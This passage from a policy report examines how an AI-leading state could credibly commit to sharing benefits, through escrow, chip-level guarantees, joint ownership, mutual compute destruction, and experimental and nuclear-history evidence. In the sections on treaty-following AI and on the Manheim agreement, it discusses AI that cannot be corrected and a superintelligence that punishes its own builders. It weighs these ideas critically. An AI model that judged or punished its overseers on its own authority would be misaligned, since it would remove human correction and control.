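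Finally, a leader that can afford to keep its promise may still break it. Most rich countries miss the United Nations aid target even though they could afford to meet it. Even a fairly kind leader may give less than it promised. In the example, a leader that cared 5% as much about the recipient as about itself would rather give 10 than nothing, but it would prefer to give about 4. It would choose to give the full 10 only if it cared roughly 12% as much. Unless something else holds the leader to its promise, the recipient will get whatever the leader prefers to give.

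## Proposed devices that would bind the leader in advance

Several proposals would have the leader give something up before it pulls ahead, so that breaking its promise later would be unattractive or impossible. Recipients would then depend less on a dominant leader's kindness. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) call such arrangements commitment devices in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Soft devices, such as fines, make breaking a promise less attractive, while hard devices remove the option, as when a commander burns the army's boats so that it cannot retreat. Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for a hard device that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible.

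Most of these proposals concern a promise not to attack, so they need some adapting to a promise to share. A recipient would want to know whether it can check that a device works, whether the leader could seize the device or grow so rich that the device stops mattering, and whether it will still apply when the leader replaces today's AI systems with better ones. The recipient would also want to know whether anyone has done something similar, so the table gives the closest precedent for each device.

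| Device | How it would bind the leader | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds the leader's money or chips and returns them only if it keeps its promise | Escrow accounts in private business |
| Automatic degradation | A breach locks or destroys some of the leader's assets | The "snapback" clause on Iran, which could restore United Nations sanctions automatically |
| Active shields | The leader's weapons work only in defence | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which stop individual officers but not their government |
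| Hardware-enabled guarantees | AI chips prove that they are following agreed rules, or enforce them | None; the United States controls and monitors chip exports by other means |
| Treaty-following AI | AI systems refuse to help break a treaty | Company documents that set out how a model should behave |
| Joint ownership | Several states control the most advanced AI together | Intelsat, a satellite system that many states owned jointly |
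| Mutually assured compute destruction | Each side can destroy the other's data centres | Nuclear deterrence |

### Escrow

Suppose the leader owes the recipient 10 a year for ten years and deposits 100 with a third party. If the third party returned the whole deposit after five years, the leader could then withhold the remaining 50. Patell and Guest see the same problem with a promise not to attack, since a leader could behave well until the release date and attack the day after. If the promise is to make regular payments, the third party can avoid this by returning 10 after each payment, so that the deposit always covers what the leader still owes.

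A leader that puts the promised payments in escrow has in effect paid everything in advance, and it can do so only with wealth it already has. The same limit applies in the bargaining models. Unlike an outright gift, escrow lets the third party return the rest of the deposit to the leader if the recipient takes some payments and then restarts its AI programme.

Patell and Guest suggest two other ways to handle the release date. The third party could return the deposit a set number of years after the leader reached an AI milestone, which would give other countries time to catch up or renegotiate. Or the leader could deposit something it can keep using. It might house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The leader would lose little by leaving them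 there indefinitely, so the two sides would not need a release date.

The stake also has to stay large enough to deter default. Suppose the leader has 4 million chips and keeps 1 million of them abroad, so that it would lose a quarter of its computing capacity by defaulting. If its total then grew a hundredfold, the same million chips would be a quarter of 1%. A leader that had agreed to keep a quarter of its chips abroad at all times would instead have 100 million at risk. If its AI income was roughly proportional to its computing capacity, defaulting would lose it about a quarter of that income, and it would be unlikely to do that to save a promised 2%.

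But a fixed share still depends on a promise, because the leader has to keep sending chips. If it stopped while its total number of chips was doubling every year, the share abroad would fall from 25% to about 12% after one year and 3% after three. The recipient would have to treat the first missed shipment as a breach, while its share was still large. Better algorithms could also let the leader do more with the chips it kept at home. Patell and Guest mention, as a speculative alternative, depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

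A leader strong enough to dominate the recipient might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the leader attack the recipient, so the leader would have to strike both at once. This helps less with a promise to share, because a leader that only wants to stop sharing doesn't need to attack the recipient. It can concentrate on the host, and might get its chips back just by threatening the host's government.

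Escrow does well in other respects. The recipient can count the money in an account or the chips in a building, and the stake covers every future AI system because it depends on whether the leader pays, not on what technology the leader has. The harder problem is getting the leader to agree. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely at present to surrender so much sovereignty, and they aren't sure it should.

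### Automatic penalties and defensive weapons

An escrow works only if the third party is willing to punish a great power. Automatic degradation imposes the penalty without anyone having to decide to. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike.

A missed payment could trigger the penalty for breaking a promise to share. A bank can confirm a missed payment much more easily than sensors can establish who started a war. But an automatic system could hardly judge whether the leader had supplied its best model or its second best. The recipient would also have a motive to fake a breach, and the leader to hide one. A harsh penalty makes false alarms more frightening, but an override to guard against them might let a dominant leader escape its commitment. Locking the leader's assets for a month would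 do less damage than destroying them, and would preserve the data centres that generate the income to be shared.

The leader could escape the penalty by building new systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that the discovery of such systems could also trigger the penalty, but this depends on someone finding them.

Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A weapon might fire only after detecting an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The missile's limit is simpler because it depends only on location. If a weapon has to detect an attack, its owner could fake one in order to strike first, or an enemy could conceal one and leave the owner undefended. Patell and Guest note that current machine-learning systems remain vulnerable to this kind of deception. Shields would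 also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, and the recipient would need to be sure that the leader was not also building ordinary weapons.

Although shields cannot force a leader to share the benefits it promised, they could stop it from attacking a recipient that restarts its AI programme after the leader breaks the deal. The threat of restarting is the recipient's main means of enforcing the deal.

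### Limits built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are proposed secure devices in AI chips that could check what the chips are doing, prove it to other countries and block whatever the agreed rules forbid. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a rule that would stop the leader's chips from running a new model for users until the leader had shared it with certain other countries. This is difficult to build without a trusted third party to hold the model, so Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would agree to share, perhaps at a market price, and enforce the agreement in other ways.

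The chips could still make sharing safer for both sides. A recipient could run the leader's model on its own flexHEG chips without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back or see how the recipient used it. At present a leader has to choose between offering access that it can cut off and handing over weights that it can never recover. The chips would add a third option, but they would secure only the models already delivered, and the leader could still keep the next one for itself.

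The recipient needs some hold over the leader to protect later deliveries. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could require a regular operating licence from other groups of states, so that each group could disable much of the others' computing capacity. This veto is meant to give a state that has fallen behind enough leverage to demand slower progress or a share of the technology, though they don't expect states to use it often. In this report's terms, a leader would be sharing power to make its promise of benefits believable.

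A leader would probably prefer to offer less, and might guarantee only that its AI would not threaten other states' survival, for instance by agreeing not to develop advanced missile defences. Aarne and Petrie warn that a recipient that accepted this could later be at a massive economic and technological disadvantage just as unforeseen weapons were appearing. The recipient may therefore do better to demand the stronger guarantee while it still has leverage.

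States could also load a set of rules into the chips and require every major participant to sign any change. Each version would expire after about three months, but a majority could extend it if the participants couldn't agree on a new one. A government that changed its mind then couldn't remove the rules from its chips on its own. It could leave gradually by making chips without the device, but that would give the others time to react, and no country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself.

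Such firmness has drawbacks. A state that secretly found a flaw in the device could free its own chips and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving its rivals bound. Bad rules would also be hard to remove, because any one participant could block the change, and governments could abuse their control over other people's computing. Partly because of the risk that a state would exploit a flaw, Aarne and Petrie think that chips which only report on compliance might make an agreement more stable. If one side left, the other could leave at once, so leaving first would bring less advantage.

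They also estimate how much temptation an agreement could withstand. If each side values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first to defect would have a 75% chance of winning, then a perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10% could be enough to keep both sides in. A simplified calculation values the present balance at 1 and both losing and catastrophe at 0. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe, and a risk of just over 11% brings it below 1. If the leader's chance of winning were 95%, the risk would have to be about 30%. A larger lead therefore also makes this kind of agreement harder to sustain.

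FlexHEGs do not yet exist, and Patell and Guest report an estimate that they could take "several years" to develop. Even then, some rules would be hard to enforce with these chips. A chip may not be able to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

### What inspectors could find

A leader can evade limits on its chips by using chips that nobody else knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and divides compliance checks into monitoring the chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two feasible. Inspectors who lose confidence in a known site can shut off its power, and the production of new chips depends on very few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and ASML makes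 all of the most advanced lithography machines.

Hidden chips are hard to find, especially in small numbers. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

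A hidden cluster of that size matters more as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous or valuable model requires. It matters to recipients in particular because the leader can't prove that it is sharing its best model without proving that it isn't running a better one elsewhere.

Methods for checking known sites are improving. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run confidential tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world without requiring rivals to agree on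 a processor they both trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but cites a finding by Brundage and colleagues that the most rigorous audits, those designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

Governments could practise verification on a smaller problem, the export of AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends measures such as auditor-directed video tours of data centres to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. The same methods might later support an international agreement, but they only detect violations and do not enforce anything by themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what should happen after a violation is discovered. A recipient could therefore have excellent evidence that the leader had cheated but no way to act on it.

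### AI systems that obey treaties

If AI systems come to do much of a government's work, they could refuse to do the parts that break its promises. *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes Maas and Olasunkanmi's definition of "treaty-following AI" as agents that loyally carry out instructions except when doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would reason about whether its plan was legal. *Mind The Gap* questions whether an AI system can really reflect on the law and reach a decision this way.

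Using such agents to protect a promised share has a more basic problem. An agent can prevent an attack by refusing to carry it out, but a leader can default by doing nothing. The agent would be useful only if it controlled the payments, and the government could then switch it off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points to the same weakness in commitment devices that depend on modifying an agent.

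The recipient would also struggle to confirm that the leader's AI followed the treaty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The leader would also have the model's weights, and Patell and Guest note that anyone who has them can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse. The leader could also use a treaty-following system to help build a successor without the restriction. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same rule.

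Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it worked. People may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a mistake, and this device is designed to prevent that. A method that could permanently bind AI systems to treaties could also bind them to malicious or badly chosen rules.

### Could AI keep promises better than governments?

Some researchers hope that advanced AI systems could commit to one another more firmly than governments can. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes several ways they might do this. Two systems might inspect each other's code and confirm that neither planned to cheat. But today's AI systems are large and opaque, and even a transparent system could have arranged something in the outside world before the inspection. Several systems could jointly build a more powerful one to judge their honesty,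 but it might have to be enormously more capable than they were. For comparison, people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Simple automatic mechanisms are easier to understand, but they can't express a complicated contract.

A good record does not prove that an AI system will keep a promise, because the system, like a rising state, may have reason to behave well only while the stakes are low. Even if an AI did make a binding promise on the leading government's behalf, the government might replace it with another AI.

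Firm commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could leave people with no recourse in a crisis and make extortion and brinkmanship easier. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* offers a slightly more hopeful view, because both parties to a good bargain want to help verify it, while the target of a threat has no reason to. But simple automatic devices, which need no cooperation from the other side, work better for threats than for trade.

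*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 2026) proposes a broad public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained, with a future AI system as the judge. A future superintelligence would probably come across this agreement in its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had built it by breaking an agreement, or it might punish them. The proposal needs no inspectors or special chips. Unusually, the leader could not escape the penalty by building a more capable AI, because that AI would be better able to impose it.

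The obvious objection is that the leader could train the AI to obey its owner and ignore old agreements. Manheim replies that even its creators wouldn't want such a system, because it would be too untrustworthy. This seems optimistic, since a government might feel much safer with an obedient AI than with one that punished it on behalf of foreigners. Many people would also object to an AI that judged governments for itself, especially if the norm it enforced turned out to be bad. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly. The agreement is aimed mainly at those who break agreements about building superintelligence, so a broken promise to share would count only if many countries had endorsed that promise too.

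### A jointly owned AI

A leader that shared ownership of its most advanced AI would have less to promise, because the recipient would already own part of it. Aarne and Petrie describe a single international project for all frontier development, which would use flexHEG chips to confirm that nobody is working outside it. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would also place development under central international control. Aarne and Petrie say a shared project is a lot to ask politically, but think something close to one might grow out of arrangements for sharing models or vetoing new ones.

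The owners would have to decide whose interests the AI should serve, and how much weight each should get. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that if the owners hold different beliefs about the world, fixed weights, such as half each, are generally inefficient, meaning that another policy would look better to at least one owner and no worse to the other. An efficient policy shifts weight towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the AI goes on to observe.

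Their example involves two people, Alice and Bob, and a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet. In general, the weights change according to the rule

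new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the owner gave to what was observed

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Owners with identical beliefs always assign the same probabilities, so their weights stay fixed.

Suppose that the United States and China own an AI equally, and that its early observations point to explosive progress, which the United States had thought 80% likely and China 20%. The weights would move from 50–50 to 80–20. A second observation that favored the American forecast as strongly would make them about 94–6. China might have signed willingly because it expected to win the bet, but it would have almost no say over the AI in the case where the AI had become most powerful.

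Critch and Russell recognise that the policy helps only if the owners are still willing to honour it after its implicit bets are settled. The losing owner would have reason to leave, and an owner that physically controlled the machines might decide it no longer needed a partner. Guaranteeing each owner a minimum weight would be less efficient but would give the loser a reason to stay. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs at the start, and does not determine the starting weights, which rivals would have to negotiate.

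### Plan A: each side can destroy the other's computers

*Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in July 2026, is the most detailed scenario so far in which a leader deliberately gives up its lead. It recommends that the United States and China make a deal in 2029, open all AI research to public view, let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, by one of its contributors, explains that both countries would control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

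Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how enforcement would rest on mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. Neither side would have to trust the other's goodwill, because both could respond to a breach.

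Forethought, a research organisation, is broadly sympathetic but doubts that the threat would work. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 while the world keeps building chips. On the AI Futures Project's own estimates, computing capacity would be about 100 times larger by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, a burst of AI-driven software progress would run about 25 times faster than without the extra chips. A burst that might have lasted a year would take about two weeks, or less than a day if the deal collapsed in 2040. A government would have very little time to notice the breach, establish what had happened and act.

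China might also choose not to carry out its threat to bomb the data centres. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also store chips beyond the other's reach, and the United States has 80% of these stored chips while China has 8%. If the United States cheated and China carried out its threat, both would lose their working data centres, and the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This would leave China further behind, so the threat is not credible in the game-theoretic sense. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat easier to believe, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

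This threat, like a nuclear one, would be even less believable as a response to a late payment. China could instead stop sending messages to a tenth of the American chips until the money arrived. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. It adds that either country could use its power over the other's economy for unrelated purposes, and that a missile launch is a far clearer signal than a disputed judgement about dangerous AI. One reply from the project's side invites the critic to propose better rules, and argues that openness combined with mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation.

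The leader would also have to agree to become vulnerable. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the parts of the plan that most attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Forethought also worries that if the deal failed after China had caught up, China might win the race that followed. Public opinion could be another obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one critic who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres there, although Mowshowitz does not think this would be especially difficult if the economics worked.

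Other countries would have less leverage over the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* says these countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. It describes this offer as "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. If the two leaders later decided to keep the wealth, a country hosting data centres might threaten to seize them, but it would have no part in the leaders' mutual threat of destruction and no "continue" messages to withhold.

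## Experiments on promises and shifting power

Historical wars are a poor test of the claim that a coming shift in power can wreck a deal, because nobody can measure how much a past government cared about the future or rerun a crisis with a smaller shift. In a laboratory, researchers can set how much the future matters to participants and how large the shift is, then watch what people do once they are strong enough to ignore a promise.

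### When the future matters more

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's bargaining model into a game for 72 students. In each round, a pair divided one dollar. The player in the leader's position proposed a split, and the recipient accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost each player 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner took the dollar in that round and every later one. Both players knew that the leader's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% after that. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue.

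Half the students played with a 70% chance of continuing and half with a 30% chance. At 70%, a pair can expect to play about 3.3 rounds, so fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to the recipient. The best deal the leader can offer is worth $1.56, so the recipient should reject every offer. At 30%, fighting is worth 80 cents, and the recipient should accept a first offer of about 73 cents.

The students played the whole set of games twice. The second time, recipients rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not, whereas the model predicts 100% and zero. The difference was only weakly significant, and it had not appeared the first time. It was much clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, where recipients rejected 61% and 35%. Some deals failed when the game was unlikely to continue because leaders offered too little, 63 cents on average when they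 needed to offer 73.

In the models of repeated exchange, a long future makes a promise more likely to be kept because each side has more to lose by ending cooperation. In Tingley's game, a long future means more rounds under a leader that has grown stronger, so the recipient has more reason to act before that happens. Both effects could apply to an AI agreement. If both sides expected it to last for decades, small, regular exchanges would be safer, but each side would also have more to lose by letting the other pull decisively ahead.

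The students' choices moved towards the model's predictions with practice, which suggests that experienced officials might follow the model more closely. To test this further, Tingley had a separate group of students play either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after it were about 9% more likely to reject a first offer, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

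### Promises with and without enforcement

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem more directly by letting some leaders bind themselves. In their main experiment, 230 students in Nanjing played 20 rounds each and earned about $10 on average. Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. In the first stage, the leader made an offer and announced a planned offer for the second. The recipient could accept or fight for all 20 tokens, with each side losing 5 tokens in a fight. The recipient's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

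In the first version, the recipient had an 80% chance of winning if it fought immediately. Fighting was then worth 11 tokens to it on average, one more than the leader could hand over in the first stage. In a second version, the recipient's initial chance was 70%, which made fighting worth 9 tokens, so the leader could hand over enough to satisfy the recipient. In a third version, the chance was again 80%, but the computer enforced the leader's announced plan.

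| Version of the game | Predicted rate of fighting in stage one | Actual rate | Rate after a generous offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, plan not binding | 100% | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift, plan not binding | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Large shift, plan binding | 0% | 44% | 32% |

A generous offer here means all 10 tokens in the first stage or, in the binding version, at least 11 over the two stages.

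When the plan was not binding, the amount the leader announced had no detectable effect on whether the recipient fought. A government offered an unenforced share of future AI income would be in a similar position to these recipients. Enforcement reduced fighting, but 42% of the binding offers totalled less than 11 tokens, and recipients rejected most of those. Likewise, an escrow account or similar device could make a promise believable without ensuring that it was large enough.

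The recipients' distrust was mostly justified. Once power had shifted, leaders in the first version offered an average of 0.47 of the second 10 tokens. But they had usually given away most of the first 10 by then, so the two players often ended up about even. This fits the bargaining models, in which a leader gives in advance and then stops, but it doesn't show that leaders who had given nothing earlier would also have kept everything.

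Some recipients fought back even when it was against their interests. Among those who reached the second stage of the first version, 11% chose to fight, mostly when the leader had offered less than half of the 20 tokens. Fighting was worth only 1 token by then, and no leader had offered less than 3 in total. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared about fairness. A cheated government might also retaliate even if doing so harmed it, which would make its threats somewhat more believable than they are in the models. But a government facing a dominant rival might be risking its survival, rather than the few tokens the students risked.

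Many recipients also accepted offers that they should refuse under the model. In the first version, a recipient could take 10 tokens for certain or fight for an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Fighting is worth slightly more on average, but a cautious person might well take the 10. The bargaining inequality assumes that players are indifferent to risk, so a real recipient might accept a deal that falls a little short of it.

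### Talking, repetition and the cost of war

Abbink and colleagues ran further versions of the game with the large shift. Players fought less often when they could exchange non-binding messages for two minutes before each round. This is a little surprising, because announced plans had made no difference. Conversation may have helped because the recipient could ask questions and the leader could make a more personal promise.

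Fighting also became less common when the same two players stayed together, in the same roles, for all 20 rounds. This need not contradict Tingley's result, because the two games repeated differently. In Tingley's game, the leader stayed strong for as long as the pair continued, whereas in the Nanjing game the recipient began every round strong again, so a leader who treated the recipient badly soon faced them at full strength. A decisive lead in AI would not reset like this, so Tingley's version is the closer analogy.

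Fighting almost disappeared when its cost rose from 5 tokens to 9, as long as the leader offered as much as it could in the first stage. It became more common when the cost fell to 1. These results support the view that a very destructive war is easier to avoid, although here too the leader had to pay in advance.

Expected growth may also make rivals less likely to fight than the bargaining models suggest. In those models, a prize that grows after the shift gives the recipient more reason to act early. Villeval describes a game in which players could keep the status quo or challenge a rival while their economic prospects were declining, constant or growing. Players fought most when their prospects were declining and least when their prospects were growing. A behavioural model that includes reciprocity and the psychological burden of conflict can explain this pattern. The pattern might not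 hold for AI if most of the growth went to the leader.

An experiment planned by Dong and Huang (2026), *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, matches the trade-offs of sharing technology more closely. In the game, deeper economic ties increase the total gains but also speed up the rising power's ascent, which the declining power can slow with sanctions. The plan, dated March 2026, contains hypotheses but no results.

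We can learn more from the laboratory games about recipients than about dominant leaders. Even after the shift, the leader in Tingley's game and in the Nanjing game had only a 70% chance of winning a fight, so it always risked punishment. The leader was also a single student deciding about a small sum, with no ministers, voters or army. Participants in RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI, described earlier, acted as government advisers, but they could not experience holding overwhelming power either.

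### Do people believe a stronger state?

Survey experiments use a realistic story instead of tokens and change one detail at a time. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), wanted to explain why US threats so often fail. They suspected that weaker states doubt US assurances more than US threats. If a state expects further demands after it gives in, it has little reason to give in. A recipient would have the same worry if the leader pressed it to close its AI programme.

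In March 2018, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to act if the United States refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. The researchers varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had later pressed Vietnam for more.

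On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence in China's assurance was about 2.0 when China was the weaker side and 1.8 when it was the stronger. A good record had a larger effect, raising average confidence from about 1.7 to 2.1. The two effects were independent, so respondents trusted a strong China with a good record slightly more than a weak China with a bad one. Both effects were modest, with China's strength accounting for less than 1% of the variation in answers and its record for about 2%.

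China's strength raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 points, twice as much as it lowered the credibility of its assurance. Respondents were therefore more willing to give in to a strong China, even though they trusted it less. A recipient might likewise accept a powerful leader's offer because it fears the consequences of refusing, so its acceptance would not prove that it expected to receive its share.

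A good record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. Patell and Guest cite this experiment as evidence that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable. But the experiment cannot show whether respondents took the record as a sign of China's character or expected China to protect its good name. If a leader were dominant, its record would still reassure a recipient only if the recipient took it as a sign of character.

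The Vietnam example suggests how a leader could make its record more informative. China was already much stronger than Vietnam, so keeping that agreement was better evidence of restraint than keeping one with an equal would have been. A leader in AI could pay a promised share to small countries that cannot punish it for breaking the promise. This would be some evidence of how it might treat a larger recipient after pulling ahead, although paying small countries also costs less.

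The respondents were ordinary Americans, and officials tend to be more patient and think further ahead. Cebul and colleagues found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. They also argue that the public is the harder test, because it may focus on the immediate threat and ignore what happens afterwards. But the survey asked Americans to judge China, whereas in the AI bargain Chinese officials would be judging the United States. The stronger side in the survey's scenario also had only regional superiority, far short of a decisive advantage.

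### The price of a broken promise

In the signalling models, a leader's reputation can bind it to a promise only if others would punish it for breaking its word. The evidence for punishment at home is mixed. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) reports that one experiment found Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but that a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

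Takei's own experiment looked at punishment from abroad and addressed a weakness in the earlier survey. In that survey, a China with a bad record had both broken its word and behaved aggressively, so respondents might have been reacting to either. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace, so the two halves differed only in whether the country had broken a promise.

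Respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. Learning of the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, though the fall for Japan was not statistically significant.

People seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. If the public in other countries reacts the same way, the United States would lose more credibility with China by breaking a promise to it than with its allies by breaking a promise to them. But it would probably value its allies' cooperation most.

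The broken promise also had little effect on how people wanted to treat the country. For both China and Japan, Takei asked about support for the country's new policy, trust in its government, trust in its citizens and willingness to work with its government. Only three of the eight results fell significantly, and willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country. Other countries might therefore stop believing an AI leader's promises but still want to buy its technology. In that case, a damaged reputation would do the leader little harm until it needed someone to trust it again.

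## The nuclear record: promises made by states that were ahead

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Before, during and after that monopoly, it promised other governments nuclear knowledge, fuel, reactors or relief from sanctions. Russia made similar promises to Ukraine in the 1990s. The table compares six of these deals and offers.

| Deal or offer | Who was ahead | What the other side gave up, or would have | Could it retaliate? | What it received | Why the promise held or failed |
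|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with Britain, 1943–58 | United States | Its wartime bomb project and most claims to commercial benefits | Weakly, by holding back uranium | Little after 1946, then weapons data from 1958 | Congress stopped the sharing, and resumed it once Britain had its own bombs |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | The Soviet bomb programme | Hardly, once the programme had stopped | Nothing, because there was no deal | Each side wanted the other to disarm first |
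| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | Five nuclear powers | The right to build nuclear weapons | Yes, by leaving on three months' notice | Civilian aid and trade, unevenly | The promise is vague and cheap to keep |
| Ukraine's disarmament, 1994 | Russia | The Soviet warheads on its soil | Not once the warheads had gone | Reactor fuel, and a pledge that Russia later broke | Both sides delivered in steps, but the pledge had no enforcement |
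| Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | United States | North Korea's plutonium production | Yes, by restarting it | Fuel oil but no reactors | America was late and North Korea enriched uranium in secret |
| Iran deal, from 2015 | United States and its partners | Most of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges | Yes, but slowly | About two years of broad sanctions relief | A new American president withdrew |

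Six cases can't show how often such promises fail, especially as historians pay more attention to deals that collapse than to deals that work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI, but warn that the period is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock could have changed how it ended. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions during those years. A single case can still prove that something is possible, such as a promise failing between close allies.

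Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments built the first nuclear programmes, whose economic value was unclear, whereas private companies build most AI and already sell it worldwide. A state also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after an attack, but AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. An AI leader would therefore have more to share than the United States had in 1945, but also more reason not to share it.

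### Britain hands over its lead

Britain was ahead at first. In September 1941 it became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Prime Minister Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned against leaving the work to the Americans. He expected the owner of a uranium enrichment plant to be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world, and did not want Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

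Within a year the positions had reversed. Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, and its leaders were reluctant to admit British scientists. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset", which Britain had to trade soon, while it still could.

Churchill and Roosevelt agreed terms at Quebec in August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed each country not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. They would exchange scientific research fully, but would share information about the design and operation of large plants only as far as this helped to finish the bomb quickly. Churchill also disclaimed any interest in post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair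 and just". The United States, which was ahead, could therefore decide how large a commercial share it owed Britain. The consent clause gave Britain much more, because it included a veto over the use of the bomb, which Justen would call power sharing.

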